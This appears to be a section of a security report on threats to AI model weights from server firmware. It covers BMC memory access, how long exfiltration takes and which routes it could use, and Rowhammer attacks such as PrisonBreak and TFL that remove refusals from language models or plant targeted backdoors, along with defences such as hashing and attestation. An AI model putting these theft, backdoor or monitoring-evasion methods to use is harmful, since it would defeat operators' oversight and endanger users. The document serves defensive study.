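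Synacktiv also used iLO to insert a module into a running Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. This took 2 minutes and 38 seconds and did not require knowing beforehand where the kernel was in memory. For a GPU server, this is more worrying than the slow reads, because code in the kernel can copy data at the host's speed instead of the BMC's. Synacktiv (2018) estimated that the original study of iLO 4 took about five person-months, which is a lot of work but feasible for a serious criminal group.

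Czarny and colleagues found that iLO 5 also has the hardware for DMA. *iDRACKAR, integrated Dell Remote Access Controller's Kind Approach to the RAM* (Iooss, 2019) reports finding no way to read host memory through Dell's iDRAC, although Moore's slides cite it as having done so. After gaining full control of the iDRAC 8 in a PowerEdge R730 server, Iooss examined possible routes to the host's memory, including the controller's virtual USB devices, its connection to the graphics card, a programmable logic chip and a hidden device on the PCIe bus, which links the processors to GPUs and other cards. None of them gave access, and an attempt to re-enable the hidden device froze the host.

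The remaining lead was a small microcontroller that manages part of the PCIe bus, and into which the iDRAC loads firmware when it starts. The paper left open whether this microcontroller could issue DMA requests, while Iooss's conference slides called it probable. The result also covers only one iDRAC generation, and iDRAC 9 has a different type of processor. So a Dell BMC might be able to read host memory, but this study is not evidence that it can.

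### Newer controllers in 2026

Supermicro and many other server makers use BMC chips from ASPEED. Moore said in his DEF CON talk that access to host memory was "proven" on iLO 4 and still in progress on ASPEED's chips.

| Controller | Reading host memory | Writing host memory |
|---|---|---|
| HPE iLO 4 | Demonstrated | Demonstrated |
| ASPEED AST2500 | Partial: only the lowest 4 gibibytes, and only if the host's settings allow it | Partial, with the same limits |
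| ASPEED AST2600 | Not established | Partial: the chip can write to high addresses, but the attack is unfinished |
| Dell iDRAC 8 | Not established | Not established |

On a server with 2 terabytes of memory, the AST2500 can reach only about 0.2% of it, which is a serious limit for an attacker who wants weights. Moore noted that this part of memory contains few useful targets. The attacker would also have to reconfigure the chip and restart the host first.

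The newer AST2600 has a path that can write to host memory but not read it. An attacker can't copy weights that way, but might be able to insert code into the host to copy them. Moore described running code on the host by DMA as "very close" on Supermicro boards, so his team had not finished it as of August 2026. The host's IOMMU, if enabled, can block DMA from both ASPEED chips, but a BMC that can change UEFI settings may be able to disable the IOMMU for the next boot.

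These results may soon be out of date. runZero is withholding technical details until vendors have had time to respond, and a method that was nearly complete in August may work by the time it publishes them.

### From host memory to GPU memory

None of these studies read a GPU's memory. The weights a GPU is using are on the GPU board, so a BMC that can read only host memory can copy them only when they are also there. Weights pass through host memory when an inference server loads a model and usually when a training run saves a checkpoint. A copy may stay there much longer, because Linux keeps recently read files in otherwise unused memory. A server with 2 to 4 terabytes of host memory has room for a whole trillion-parameter model.

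Some devices can read GPU memory directly because the system maps part of it to addresses on the PCIe bus. A network card can use these addresses to exchange data with a GPU without going through host memory. A BMC might be able to use them too, depending on the IOMMU and the switches between the BMC and the GPU, but there are no published tests of this on a GPU server.

An attacker who controls the host's operating system can use the GPU driver, which normally copies data between GPU and host memory. Malicious code in the kernel could probably make the driver copy the weights, unless confidential computing keeps the host out of GPU memory. The attacker could also read checkpoints from the storage the server uses and copy the passwords and keys stored on the host.

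Taking over the host at boot is probably a bigger threat to weights than reading memory through the BMC, because nearly every BMC can control how its host starts, while only HPE's are publicly known to read host memory. The attack requires a restart, which stops the running job and clears host and GPU memory. But the attacker could wait for a planned restart, such as one after a repair or firmware update, and let the altered system run until the operator reloads the model.

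### How long a terabyte takes

The 1-terabyte model used as an example earlier comes to 8 trillion bits. RAND regards the size of leading models as an advantage for defenders, because it makes copying easier to monitor or prevent. How much of an advantage depends on the slower of two speeds, the one at which the implant reads the data and the one at which it sends it:

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes / slower speed in bits per second

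| What the attacker copies | At 1 Mb/s | At 100 Mb/s | At 1 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 32-byte key | Under a millisecond | Under a millisecond | Under a millisecond |
| A 200 MB fine-tuning add-on | 27 minutes | 16 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| A trillion parameters at half a byte each | 46 days | 11 hours | 1.1 hours |
| A trillion parameters at one byte each | 93 days | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 10 TB of training data | 2.5 years | 9 days | 22 hours |

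These times leave out network overhead and interruptions. An iLO 4 reading 1 megabyte a second would take nearly 12 days to copy a terabyte, even over a gigabit connection. An implant confined to the 16-megabyte window that Moore describes would need to refill it about 60,000 times to copy that much. However, the window is not a firm limit, because Czarny and colleagues' firmware also read addresses outside it.

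Lossless compression helps an attacker only a little, because trained weights look almost random. Reducing the precision of each parameter from one byte to half a byte saves more, halving the transfer, but usually makes the model somewhat worse. A BMC's small processor is poorly suited to converting a trillion parameters, but the host or its GPUs could do it quickly.

Model size may offer no protection to a company that has fine-tuned a public model. A common fine-tuning method stores the result as a small add-on to the original weights. The table assumes the add-on is 200 megabytes. Anyone who steals it can legally download the original weights.

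### Models spread over many servers

An attacker may need to compromise only one inference server to steal a model that is in use. To steal a model during training, they would have to compromise several servers, intercept the weights as the servers exchange them, or wait for a checkpoint.

Another problem with copying slowly from a live training run is that the weights change at every step. A copy that takes days would combine pieces from thousands of versions of the model and would probably be of little use. Checkpoints and the weights on inference servers don't change this way, so they are better targets.

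An attacker can also make a theft harder to notice by splitting it across many servers. If a provider runs the same model on 100 servers and the attacker controls all of them, each server needs to send only 10 gigabytes, which takes 22 hours at 1 Mb/s. An alarm that monitors each server separately might not go off, so operators should also monitor total outgoing traffic across the fleet.

An attacker who controls one BMC may be able to reach the others by recovering the passwords stored on it. According to Moore, Supermicro's BMCs encrypt stored passwords with a key that is the same in every copy of the firmware, so anyone with the public firmware file can decrypt an exported password database. OpenBMC uses a separate key for each machine but stores it next to the passwords. Lenovo keeps its keys in a separate security chip on each board. In all three cases, an attacker who recovers a password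 that the operator has reused can use it to log in to the rest of the fleet.

### Stealing a key instead

A 32-byte key is about 31 billion times smaller than a terabyte of weights. The attacker can read it in a fraction of a second and hide it in almost any network traffic, so limits on the volume of outgoing data don't help. Iooss's slides list disk encryption keys first among the reasons an attacker would want access to host memory.

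An attacker who steals a disk encryption key also needs the encrypted drive or a copy of its contents. A technician who removes failed drives could provide one. A credential for the storage servers is more dangerous, because the attacker can use it to download a finished checkpoint to a different machine. Monitoring only the compromised GPU server's traffic would miss this theft, because that server never sends the weights.

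This works only if the other machine can reach the storage servers and they accept the credential from it. An operator can use credentials that expire within minutes or work only from a particular server. The storage servers' logs should also record an unfamiliar machine downloading a terabyte. These measures are less effective if the attacker still controls the original host, because the attacker can request the checkpoint from there.

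### How training data differs

Training data is often larger than the model. RAND cites a rumour that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was trained on more than 10 terabytes. Collections of images and video can be much larger. Text usually compresses to a fraction of its size, so an attacker could send it faster than the table shows if the implant or host compressed it first.

A large dataset is stored in full on the storage servers, so an implant on one GPU server would have access to only part of it at a time. A DPU or drive implant might collect more of it over a long training run without accessing the host's memory.

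However, an attacker seldom needs the whole training dataset. Stealing a few gigabytes of medical records or customers' conversations can do serious harm, and copying 5 gigabytes at 1 Mb/s takes about 11 hours. Size therefore protects private training data much less than it protects a large model, and operators should give the most sensitive data its own access controls.

### Ways out of the data centre

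A BMC with its own management port can send data without involving the host's network. Security tools in the host's operating system won't detect this traffic, but the management network's switches and gateways can. It should stand out there, because a BMC normally sends small amounts of data, such as temperature readings and console output. Even at 1 Mb/s, an implant would send almost 11 gigabytes a day.

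To send data out over the management network, an implant also needs a route from that network to the attacker. Chamorro and Weekly explain in *Cloudflare's approach to handling BMC vulnerabilities* that each of Cloudflare's management networks is accessible only within its own data centre, and that administrators have to connect through designated machines. An implant on such a network would have to compromise one of those machines or find another way out. Cloudflare also logs BMC logins, console use, restarts and firmware updates. These logs can show an attacker using the BMC's normal functions, but an implant that controls the BMC might omit its own activity.

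If the BMC shares a port with the host, its traffic leaves through the host's network card. The link between the BMC and that card typically runs at 100 Mb/s, so a terabyte would take at least 22 hours. The traffic is still invisible to the host's operating system, but it is visible at the switch, where the BMC's own hardware address distinguishes it from the host's traffic. An implant might also get off a well-guarded management network by using the IPMI command that moves a BMC to the shared port. Moore found that the command requires Administrator rights on Dell, Lenovo and Cisco controllers but only Operator rights on Huawei's.

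The host's own network is much faster, with some cards carrying hundreds of gigabits a second. Large transfers are normal there, so a terabyte moving to another internal server may not look suspicious, but one going to an unfamiliar internet address should, if someone is monitoring traffic that leaves the network. Security software on the host could also detect the transfer, though not reliably if the attacker controls the operating system.

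| Way out | Likely speed | Can the host's operating system see it? | Where to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The BMC's management port | Up to 1 Gb/s on many servers | No | Management switches and gateways |
| A port shared with the host | About 100 Mb/s | No | The host's network switch, by hardware address |
| The host's own network | Up to hundreds of Gb/s | Yes, unless the attacker has altered it | Network edge and storage logs |

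An attacker can also combine these routes. Malware on the host could pass weights to the BMC over the internal link between them, and the BMC would then send them out through the management port, bypassing firewalls on the host's network. A BMC that has taken over the host can instead send data over the host's faster network connection.

Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, mentions a less obvious route, which is to hide stolen data in the model's own output. An inference server has to send responses to customers, so an attacker could pose as a customer to receive the data. Each response carries little data, so this method is slow for a terabyte of weights but fast enough for a key.

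### Publicly known thefts

There is no publicly documented theft of model weights through firmware. Moore's chronology of attacks on BMCs includes no stolen model. RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models were from Meta and the French company Mistral, and neither leak required a firmware implant. Meta had given its model to outside researchers before it appeared online in 2023, and Mistral blamed its 2024 leak on an employee of a customer with early access.

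## How an implant could alter weights, data or computation

An implant that can write to memory or storage could change a model, its training data or its results. This is easier than theft in one respect, because the attacker doesn't have to send a terabyte out of the data centre. Changing a few bytes may be enough to break the model or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen.

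| Target | Access the attacker needs | Likely damage | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored checkpoints | The storage servers, or a DPU or drive that handles the file | Corruption or a backdoor on every server that loads the file | A hash from before the file was stored, compared at load |
| Training data on its way to the GPU | A DPU that handles unencrypted data, a drive, or host memory | A flaw or backdoor that the model learns and keeps | Hashes of the data, compared as close to the GPU as possible |
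| Weights in memory | Write access to host or GPU memory | Anything from gibberish to one wrong answer, until the server reloads the model | Hashes of the weights at intervals |
| The computation | The code running on the GPU, the GPU's firmware, or a processor's voltage | Wrong results from correct weights | The same calculation on another machine |

Stored checkpoints give an attacker the most time. The attacker could copy a checkpoint, retrain the copy on their own machines and put the altered version back. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) notes that changes to weights or delivered checkpoints bypass any checks on the training data. To catch such a swap, the server should hash the bytes it has loaded into memory, because a malicious drive could return the genuine file to a checking program and the altered one to the program that loads the model.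 Hashing won't detect the change if an implant altered the weights on the machine that saved them, before the original hash was computed.

An attacker can plant a backdoor by altering a small fraction of the training samples, the most studied method according to the same survey. An implant in a DPU or drive could alter the samples on their way to the GPU. The stored dataset would stay clean, so an investigator who inspected it later would find nothing. The implant would have to recognise suitable samples as they passed in pieces, and no published experiment does this. If the storage server and the host use encryption that detects changes, a DPU without the keys can't alter the data unnoticed.

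### One changed bit

Language models often store each weight as a 16-bit number, with one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten bits for the fraction (the mantissa):

value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + mantissa / 1024)

The number 0.5 has a stored exponent of 14 and a mantissa of 0. The top exponent bit is worth 16, so flipping it raises the stored exponent to 30 and the value to 2^15, or 32,768.

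| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | About 0.5005 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 |

Most weights are smaller than 1, and for nearly all of these the same flip multiplies the value by 65,536. In bfloat16, another common 16-bit format, which has eight exponent bits, the flip would turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38. Models that store weights as 8-bit integers are more robust. A flip can't take the stored number outside the range −128 to 127, so an attacker usually needs more flips (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026, *TFL*).

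A weight of 32,768 produces a value far larger than the others the model adds to it, and the error spreads through the later layers. The output is usually nonsense on almost any input, so a user would notice within a few requests. A targeted change alters a few weights by moderate amounts that matter only for certain inputs, so the model answers other questions as before and its average test score hardly changes.

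*Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) found that some of the less damaging bit flips made models produce frequent line breaks or blank spaces. An operator who checks only accuracy could miss these signs.

### GPUHammer and its successors

The best experiments on altered bits in GPU memory use Rowhammer, the method behind the GPUBreach attack described earlier. An ordinary GPU program can flip bits by repeatedly reading rows of memory, which makes charge leak from cells in neighboring rows. These attacks cause memory faults without a firmware implant, but they show how a few altered bits affect a model.

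*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports the first such attack on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. The attacker and the victim took turns on the same GPU, and error correction was off. The researchers found eight flippable bits in the four memory banks they tested. They used four of those bits against five image-recognition models with 16-bit weights, making 50 attempts per model and reporting the worst result.

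The damage depended almost entirely on which bit changed. Two of the four flips hit the top exponent bit and cut accuracy from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, the score expected from guessing at random among 1,000 categories. On average, eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99% of a model's accuracy. The other two flips hit the mantissa and never lowered accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

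Four more attacks on the same card followed in 2026.

| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte on the A6000 | Error correction | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Off | Ruined image models |
| GeForge | 18 | Off | Control of the host, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Off | Control of the host, even with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Off | Control of the host, with the IOMMU off |
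| GPUThor | 114,488 | Off for this count, on for later tests | Control of the host despite error correction |

In the result most relevant to sabotage, *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used bit flips to gain access to all of the GPU's memory. They then changed a single branch instruction in cuBLAS, the NVIDIA library that models use for matrix arithmetic, which cut the accuracy of several models from as much as 80% to zero. The weights remained correct, so a hash of them would have matched. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, that a single flip in the code that runs a model evaded all known defences, mainly because those defences examined the model, not the code.

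### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores check bits alongside the data. On cards like the A6000, it can correct one flipped bit and detect two in each block of data, which is probably 16 bytes. If three or more bits flip, it may "correct" the data to a wrong value without reporting an error. ECC stopped the earlier attacks, but many operators leave it off on these cards. In the GPUHammer tests, turning it on used about 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%.

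Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) showed in *GPUThor* that ECC is not enough. They found a way to hammer the target rows much harder and, with ECC off, got 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards. These included 387 cases of two flips in the same block and two cases of three. With ECC on, which they could test only on the A6000, they caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each error crashed every program on the GPU and forced a reset.

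They also took control of the host with ECC on. The preparation took about four days and the attack under two minutes. One version exploited a silent three-bit error and worked even with the IOMMU on. The other needed the IOMMU off and exploited two-bit errors, which the card detects but takes about 10 milliseconds to act on.

These results don't transfer directly to the GPUs in large AI servers. GPUThor caused no flips on the cards with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that the team tested, nor on newer GDDR6 cards. GPUHammer had also failed on the A100, which uses HBM. HBM in recent GPUs has its own error correction, which may hide single flips without preventing them. The lack of observed flips is encouraging, but the researchers had tuned their attack to a different kind of memory.

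NVIDIA updated its advice in August 2026. According to OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power for research, the company recommends ECC together with IOMMU isolation, data-centre products for more sensitive work, and monitoring for memory errors and unexpected GPU resets. Error counts are a useful warning but incomplete. Lin and colleagues found that the A6000's count of corrected errors largely stops rising after a few thousand, and that silent three-bit errors don't trigger the card's process for retiring damaged rows.

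### Backdoors and lost safeguards

*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) shows that flipping one bit can plant a backdoor in an image classifier. The attack, OneFlip, targets models with 32-bit weights. Across four datasets and several model designs, the backdoored models gave the attacker's chosen answer for an average of 99.6% of images containing the trigger. Accuracy on normal images fell by an average of 0.06%, or about six images in a test of 10,000, which is too few for most operators to investigate. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* describes a similar attack, SOLEFLIP, on models with lower-precision weights.

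OneFlip flips a bit between the two extremes in the example above. Li and colleagues explain in their conference slides that flipping the top exponent bit breaks the model entirely, while flipping a mantissa bit has too little effect to create a backdoor. The attacker must know the model's weights to find a suitable bit, and must run a program on the same machine as the model.

Rowhammer may not be able to flip the bits a planned backdoor needs. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ROBBIN* that earlier attacks typically reported one favourable result on one device. Only a tiny share of memory cells are vulnerable, their positions differ from chip to chip, and hammering also flips bits the attacker didn't want to change. ROBBIN accounts for all of a chip's flips when it designs the backdoor. On three DDR4 memory chips, it achieved close to 90% success while keeping accuracy above 83%.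 The two models it attacked usually score above 90% on the dataset used, so this backdoor could be easier to notice than OneFlip's.

Language models are also vulnerable. In *PrisonBreak*, Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024) removed the refusals of ten open models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters by changing 5 to 25 bits in each. The altered models complied with 80% to 98% of harmful requests and performed almost as well as before on ordinary tasks. The researchers then carried out the attack physically on an A6000 with ECC off, using only two vulnerable places in the card's memory, and succeeded with five models at rates of 69% to 91%.

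With an attack called TFL, Guo and colleagues changed a model's answers to chosen questions using fewer than 50 bit flips, and affected its other answers much less than earlier attacks had. In their example, the altered model names William Henry Harrison as the first US president but still answers unrelated questions correctly. They tested TFL on Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models. They focus on choosing which bits to change, and assume that an attacker could flip them with Rowhammer.

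All of these attacks start from knowledge of the weights. Anyone can download a public model's weights, but an attacker would normally have to steal a copy of a private model before designing a targeted change, although Coalson and colleagues found that some of their bit flips also worked on related models with the same architecture and pretraining. An operator who learns of a theft should therefore also check the copies still in service for changes.

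### PMFault and the processor's voltage

In *PMFault*, Chen and Oswald (2023) caused wrong calculations through a server's management hardware. Their main test machine had a Supermicro X11SSL-CF motherboard, on which the BMC shared a bus with the regulator that sets the processor's voltage. An attacker with administrator rights on the host could reach this bus through the BMC without a BMC password. An attacker could also reach it by installing altered BMC firmware, which this generation of boards did not check properly.

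The researchers gradually lowered the voltage while the processor computed digital signatures inside an SGX enclave, a protected area that Intel designed to keep secrets even from the host's administrator. In 253 tests over about nine hours, they caused 194 faults, 66 of which produced a wrong signature that let them recover the private key. Intel had already blocked an earlier attack that used the processor's own voltage controls, but PMFault bypassed that fix by changing the voltage through the motherboard.

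They also raised the voltage to almost twice the processor's rated maximum. This permanently destroyed a Xeon processor within seconds, and a second one when they repeated the test. On an ASRock board, they could switch off the processor's power, and restoring it required someone to disconnect the server from the mains. Attacks like these may be enough to stop a training run.

Two other Supermicro X11 boards crashed when the team lowered their voltage remotely. A newer X12 board resisted the attack because its BMC checked firmware signatures and filtered commands to the regulator. Binarly later got past the signature checks on another X12 board, as described earlier, so the filter may matter more than it seemed to in 2023.

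None of the PMFault tests involved a GPU or an AI model, and lowering the voltage until something fails is too crude to target one weight or one answer. However, *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026) describes an attack that works with a crude fault. The attacker prepares a model with a dormant backdoor. A voltage glitch or electromagnetic pulse during the computation then activates it without changing the weights in memory. The experiments used small embedded chips, and a BMC might not be able to change a GPU's voltage at the right moment.

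### From these experiments to a firmware implant

Rowhammer attackers can flip bits only in weak memory cells. An implant with write access to the same memory could set any bit to any value, with no unwanted flips. Results like OneFlip's and TFL's are a better guide to what such an implant could do than the lower success rates of physical attacks. The implant would still have to find the weights in memory, which is difficult for a BMC but much easier for code in the host's kernel.

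ECC would not detect or correct malicious values written by this implant, because the memory hardware computes new check bits for every normal write. The absence of errors with ECC turned on is therefore some evidence against Rowhammer but no evidence against an implant.

| Step | Status | Where |
|---|---|---|
| A few changed bits in GPU memory ruin a model or remove its refusals | Demonstrated | RTX A6000 with ECC off |
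| One changed bit plants a backdoor | Demonstrated | Image classifiers |
| Changed code in GPU memory gives wrong results from correct weights | Demonstrated | RTX A6000 with ECC off |
| Malicious GPU firmware changes a model's results | Demonstrated | Arm's Mali GPUs, which do not check firmware signatures |
| A BMC writes to the memory of a running host | Demonstrated | HPE's iLO 4 |
| Commands through a BMC cause wrong calculations | Demonstrated | An older Supermicro board |
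| An implant in an AI server alters checkpoints, training data or a large model's weights | Inferred | No public experiment or attack |

The last step seems feasible for an attacker who already controls the host, because it needs only ordinary write access. It is more speculative for an implant confined to a BMC or a data-centre GPU.

### Ordinary faults as cover

Hardware sometimes produces wrong results without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) explains that the cause is usually a hidden defect that shows only under certain conditions or after long use. In training runs on real faulty hardware, the training loss (the measure of error that operators watch) stayed similar to that of a healthy run, but the weights drifted from the correct ones.

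*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found that some faults look like harmless numerical noise, while others cause sudden jumps in the loss or stop the model from improving. A fault's location also matters. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that faults in the part of a model that determines which words to relate to each other caused lasting deviations. In the backward pass, where training computes its corrections, the size of the numbers mattered more than the location.

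This makes sabotage easy to mistake for an ordinary hardware fault. An engineer who sees an unexplained jump in the loss will reasonably suspect a bad GPU, go back to an earlier checkpoint and replace the GPU. If the cause was an implant in the BMC or a DPU, replacing the GPU won't remove it. If the suspect GPU works properly in another server and its replacement starts to fail in the old one, the rest of the old server needs an inspection. This pattern doesn't prove sabotage, because an ordinary fault in the power supply or the board could also produce it.

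The pattern of wrong results may also help distinguish an implant from a defective chip. Errors from a defective chip should not consistently favour one customer, topic or answer, so errors that do are suspicious. But an operator can see this pattern only by keeping examples of the errors, and many would just restart the job.

### Hashes of the weights

Hashing a finished model each time it is loaded takes little compute and is effective at detecting changes made in storage or transit. Someone should sign the correct hash when training ends and keep it away from the servers that will load the model. Lin and colleagues mention checksums among the defences against bit flips in GPU memory, but a cryptographic hash is safer against a deliberate attacker.

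The weights can still change after loading, so the server should repeat the hash check on the copy in GPU memory. An attacker who knew the schedule could restore the original weights just before each check, which is a reason to vary the times. A bigger weakness is that the host usually runs the check, so an implant that controls the host can report the expected hash whatever the memory contains. Firmware attestation can make the report more trustworthy, but it does not show that the weights are correct.

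During training, the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. In many training runs, however, several groups of GPUs hold copies of the same weights that should stay identical. Comparing the copies' hashes would reveal a change to one of them, including drift caused by faulty hardware. The comparison would not reveal poisoned data or a false gradient, because the servers share their gradients and apply the same harmful update to every copy.

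### Repeated computation

An operator can detect altered code or a faulty processor by running the same calculation on another machine and comparing the results. The second machine should have its own verified copy of the weights, because if both machines load the same altered checkpoint, they will produce the same wrong result.

The checks with the lowest overhead repeat computations on the same hardware. Altenbernd and colleagues watched for suspicious updates and then repeated the latest training step, which limited the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. TrainSDC recomputes only the most vulnerable part and adds other safeguards, increasing running time by 1.65% to 6.76%. Xia and colleagues tested it on models of about 1 billion parameters or less. Both methods are designed for accidental errors. A transient fault probably won't recur when the server repeats the computation,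 but an implant could make the same change again.

Checking results on a different machine helps only if that machine does not have the same implant. Two identical servers with the same firmware version and the same administrators are a weak check on each other. Different hardware is more independent, but its results are harder to compare because different GPUs round numbers differently and add them in different orders. The operator therefore has to accept small differences, and an attacker could try to keep changes small enough to be accepted.

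Repeating all the work would double the cost, so an operator would normally repeat a random sample. If the attacker can't tell which answers the operator will recheck, the chance of missing every altered answer is:

chance of missing all = (1 − share rechecked)^(number of altered answers)

If the operator rechecks a random 1% of answers, it would miss an attacker who alters 500 answers less than 1% of the time, but one who alters ten about 90% of the time. Random rechecks therefore usually catch widespread sabotage but will probably miss a backdoor that someone uses only a few times. High-stakes answers may justify a full second run.

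### Held-out tests

A held-out test uses examples the model did not see in training. On the production server, this test would catch GPUHammer's damage almost immediately, since a model that falls to 0.1% accuracy gets nearly every example wrong. It would probably miss OneFlip, because the test images don't contain the trigger and six extra errors in 10,000 look like chance. It would reveal TFL's change only if it included one of the questions whose answers TFL altered.

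Which questions the operator asks therefore matters more than how many. PrisonBreak leaves ordinary performance almost intact, but a few dozen harmful requests that the original model refused would expose it, because the altered model complies with most of them. The operator should send these requests through the same route as customers' requests and compare the answers with a verified copy's. Testing the checkpoint only in a laboratory would reveal whether the checkpoint itself was altered, but would miss changes in the production server's memory or code.

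## Checking firmware by signature, measurement and attestation

Firmware checks compare what each component on a server loads at start-up with what its vendor released. They can therefore show which component has been altered, whereas tests of a model's answers can show only that something on the server is wrong. An operator can run firmware checks automatically across thousands of servers. They are effective against an implant that replaces firmware in flash, but much less effective against one that hides in stored settings or in memory.

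### Three separate questions

A vendor that describes its firmware as "verified" may have answered any of three questions.

| Question | Method | What happens if the firmware is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Did the vendor sign this firmware? | Secure boot | The component refuses to run it |
| Which firmware did the component load? | Measured boot | The component runs it but records its hash |
| Is the firmware still behaving as it did when it loaded? | Runtime checking | Depends on the tool, usually an alarm |

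Secure boot, in the general sense, is any start-up process in which each stage checks the signature on the next. UEFI's Secure Boot does this for the program that loads the operating system, and NVIDIA's GPUs do it for their own firmware. Measured boot records what runs but doesn't block any of it, and the record is useful only if somebody reads it. In attestation, a device sends that record to another machine, with proof of the record's origin.

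The two boot methods need different keys. Ruiloba Portilla points out that secure boot needs only a public key on the device. The key is not secret, so the device just has to stop anyone from replacing it. For attestation, the device needs its own private key, and anyone who obtains it can forge the device's reports.

Old firmware with a known flaw can pass a signature check because its signature is still valid, but its measurement shows that it is old. An implant that exists only in memory changes neither the signature nor the measurement, so only a runtime check could find it.

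### One attestation, step by step

Measured boot keeps its record in a register, a small store inside a security chip. On the host, this chip is usually a trusted platform module (TPM). Software can't write a value of its choice to the register. It can only submit a hash, which the chip combines with the existing value:

new = H(old || measurement)

H is a cryptographic hash function, and || means joining two values end to end. A complete attestation has six steps:

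1. A reset returns the register to a fixed starting value, such as zero. The root of trust, usually permanent code in a chip, hashes the first stage of firmware and folds the hash into the register.
2. The root of trust starts that stage. The stage then hashes the next one, folds in the result and starts it, and so on up to the operating system.
3. Later, a verifier (a program on another machine) sends the server a fresh random number, called a nonce.
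4. The security chip signs the register's value together with the nonce, using a private key that never leaves the chip.
5. The verifier checks the signature, the certificates that link the key to the chip's manufacturer, and the nonce. Without the nonce, an attacker could record a report while the server was clean and send it again later.
6. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, which are the hashes of genuine firmware.

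Suppose that a server has three stages, whose genuine hashes are m1, m2 and m3. During a normal start, the register takes these values:

R1 = H(0 || m1)

R2 = H(R1 || m2)

R3 = H(R2 || m3)

An attacker now replaces stage 2 with a malicious version whose hash is m2′. Stage 1 is still genuine, so it hashes the new stage 2 before starting it, and the register becomes H(R1 || m2′) instead of R2. Only then does the malicious code run. It can submit any false hash x for stage 3, but to reach the expected final value, the attacker needs an x for which:

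H(H(R1 || m2′) || x) = R3

The only known way to find such an x is to guess. With the 384-bit hashes that NVIDIA uses, this would take about 2^384 attempts, far more than any attacker could make. The malicious code also can't return the register to R1, because only a reset clears the register, and after a reset the genuine stage 1 measures stage 2 again.

A wrong final value doesn't show which stage changed, so the server also sends a log of the individual hashes. The verifier recomputes the register from the log, and any false entry makes the result differ from the register's actual value. In this example, the verifier would find m2′ in the log. It should then ignore the entry for stage 3, because the malicious stage 2 submitted it.

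All of this depends on the root of trust. If an attacker could change its code, the altered code could submit m1 while starting something else, and every later value would look correct. Regenscheid (2017) writes in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* that a root of trust must be secure by design because "its misbehavior cannot be detected". Each stage must also run exactly the copy it hashed, which Hasan tried to ensure on Mali GPUs.

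### The NIST model of protection, detection and recovery

Regenscheid wrote these guidelines for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published the final version as SP 800-193 in May 2018. They apply to the firmware of every important device in a server, including GPUs, network cards and drives. The 2017 public draft sets out three principles, each with its own root of trust. The failures in the last column come from the BMCs discussed earlier.

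| Principle | What the device must do | A failure of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Accept only signed updates, leave no way around the check, and block unauthorised returns to a vulnerable version | Supermicro BMCs installed altered firmware |
| Detection | Check firmware before running it, using a part that stays trustworthy even after an attack on the firmware | Nothing checked iLO 4's bootloader |
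| Recovery | Restore genuine firmware even if the running firmware is malicious | iLOBleed faked its own removal by update |

Some devices are too simple to do all this alone. The guidelines let them rely on another device, such as a root-of-trust chip on the motherboard, if that device meets the requirements itself and the two communicate securely.

The draft also defines three grades. In a "Protected" server, all critical devices resist unauthorised changes, but some may be unable to repair themselves. In a "Recoverable" one, they can detect corruption and restore genuine firmware. In a "Resilient" one, they can do all three. A grade applies to the whole server only if every device the server needs to start and work properly meets it, so buyers should ask which grade and which devices a vendor's claim covers.

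Configuration is harder to protect than code because administrators are supposed to change it. The guidelines require devices to accept changes only through defined interfaces, check that the new data is well-formed, and obtain an administrator's authorisation. Regenscheid acknowledges that an attacker may be able to use the same interfaces to make changes that are well-formed but wrong.

Recovery can also restore the flaw that let the attacker in, if the recovery policy specifies a firmware version that contains it. The device may then be attacked again. Overwriting the firmware can destroy evidence too, so Regenscheid recommends keeping a copy of the attacked version where practical.

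The guidelines leave runtime integrity checks optional. A device must protect its most critical firmware from interference while it runs, but after start-up it doesn't have to check again that the protection worked. A server could therefore comply fully and still have no way to detect an implant that entered memory after start-up.

### DICE and a new identity at each stage

If any firmware on a device could read its attestation key, an implant could use the key to sign a false report. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, avoids this by deriving a new secret for each stage of start-up.

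Google's *Open Profile for DICE* fills in the details. Each device has a unique secret that only its permanent start-up code can read. That code measures the first stage of firmware and calculates a secret for it:

next secret = KDF(current secret; hash of the next stage's code, configuration and other properties)

KDF is a key derivation function, which always gives the same output for the same inputs, but nobody can work backwards from the output to the current secret. The start-up code then locks its own secret until the next reset and passes the new secret to the first stage, which repeats the process for the second stage. Each stage also derives a key pair from its secret, and the stage before it signs a certificate for the public key.

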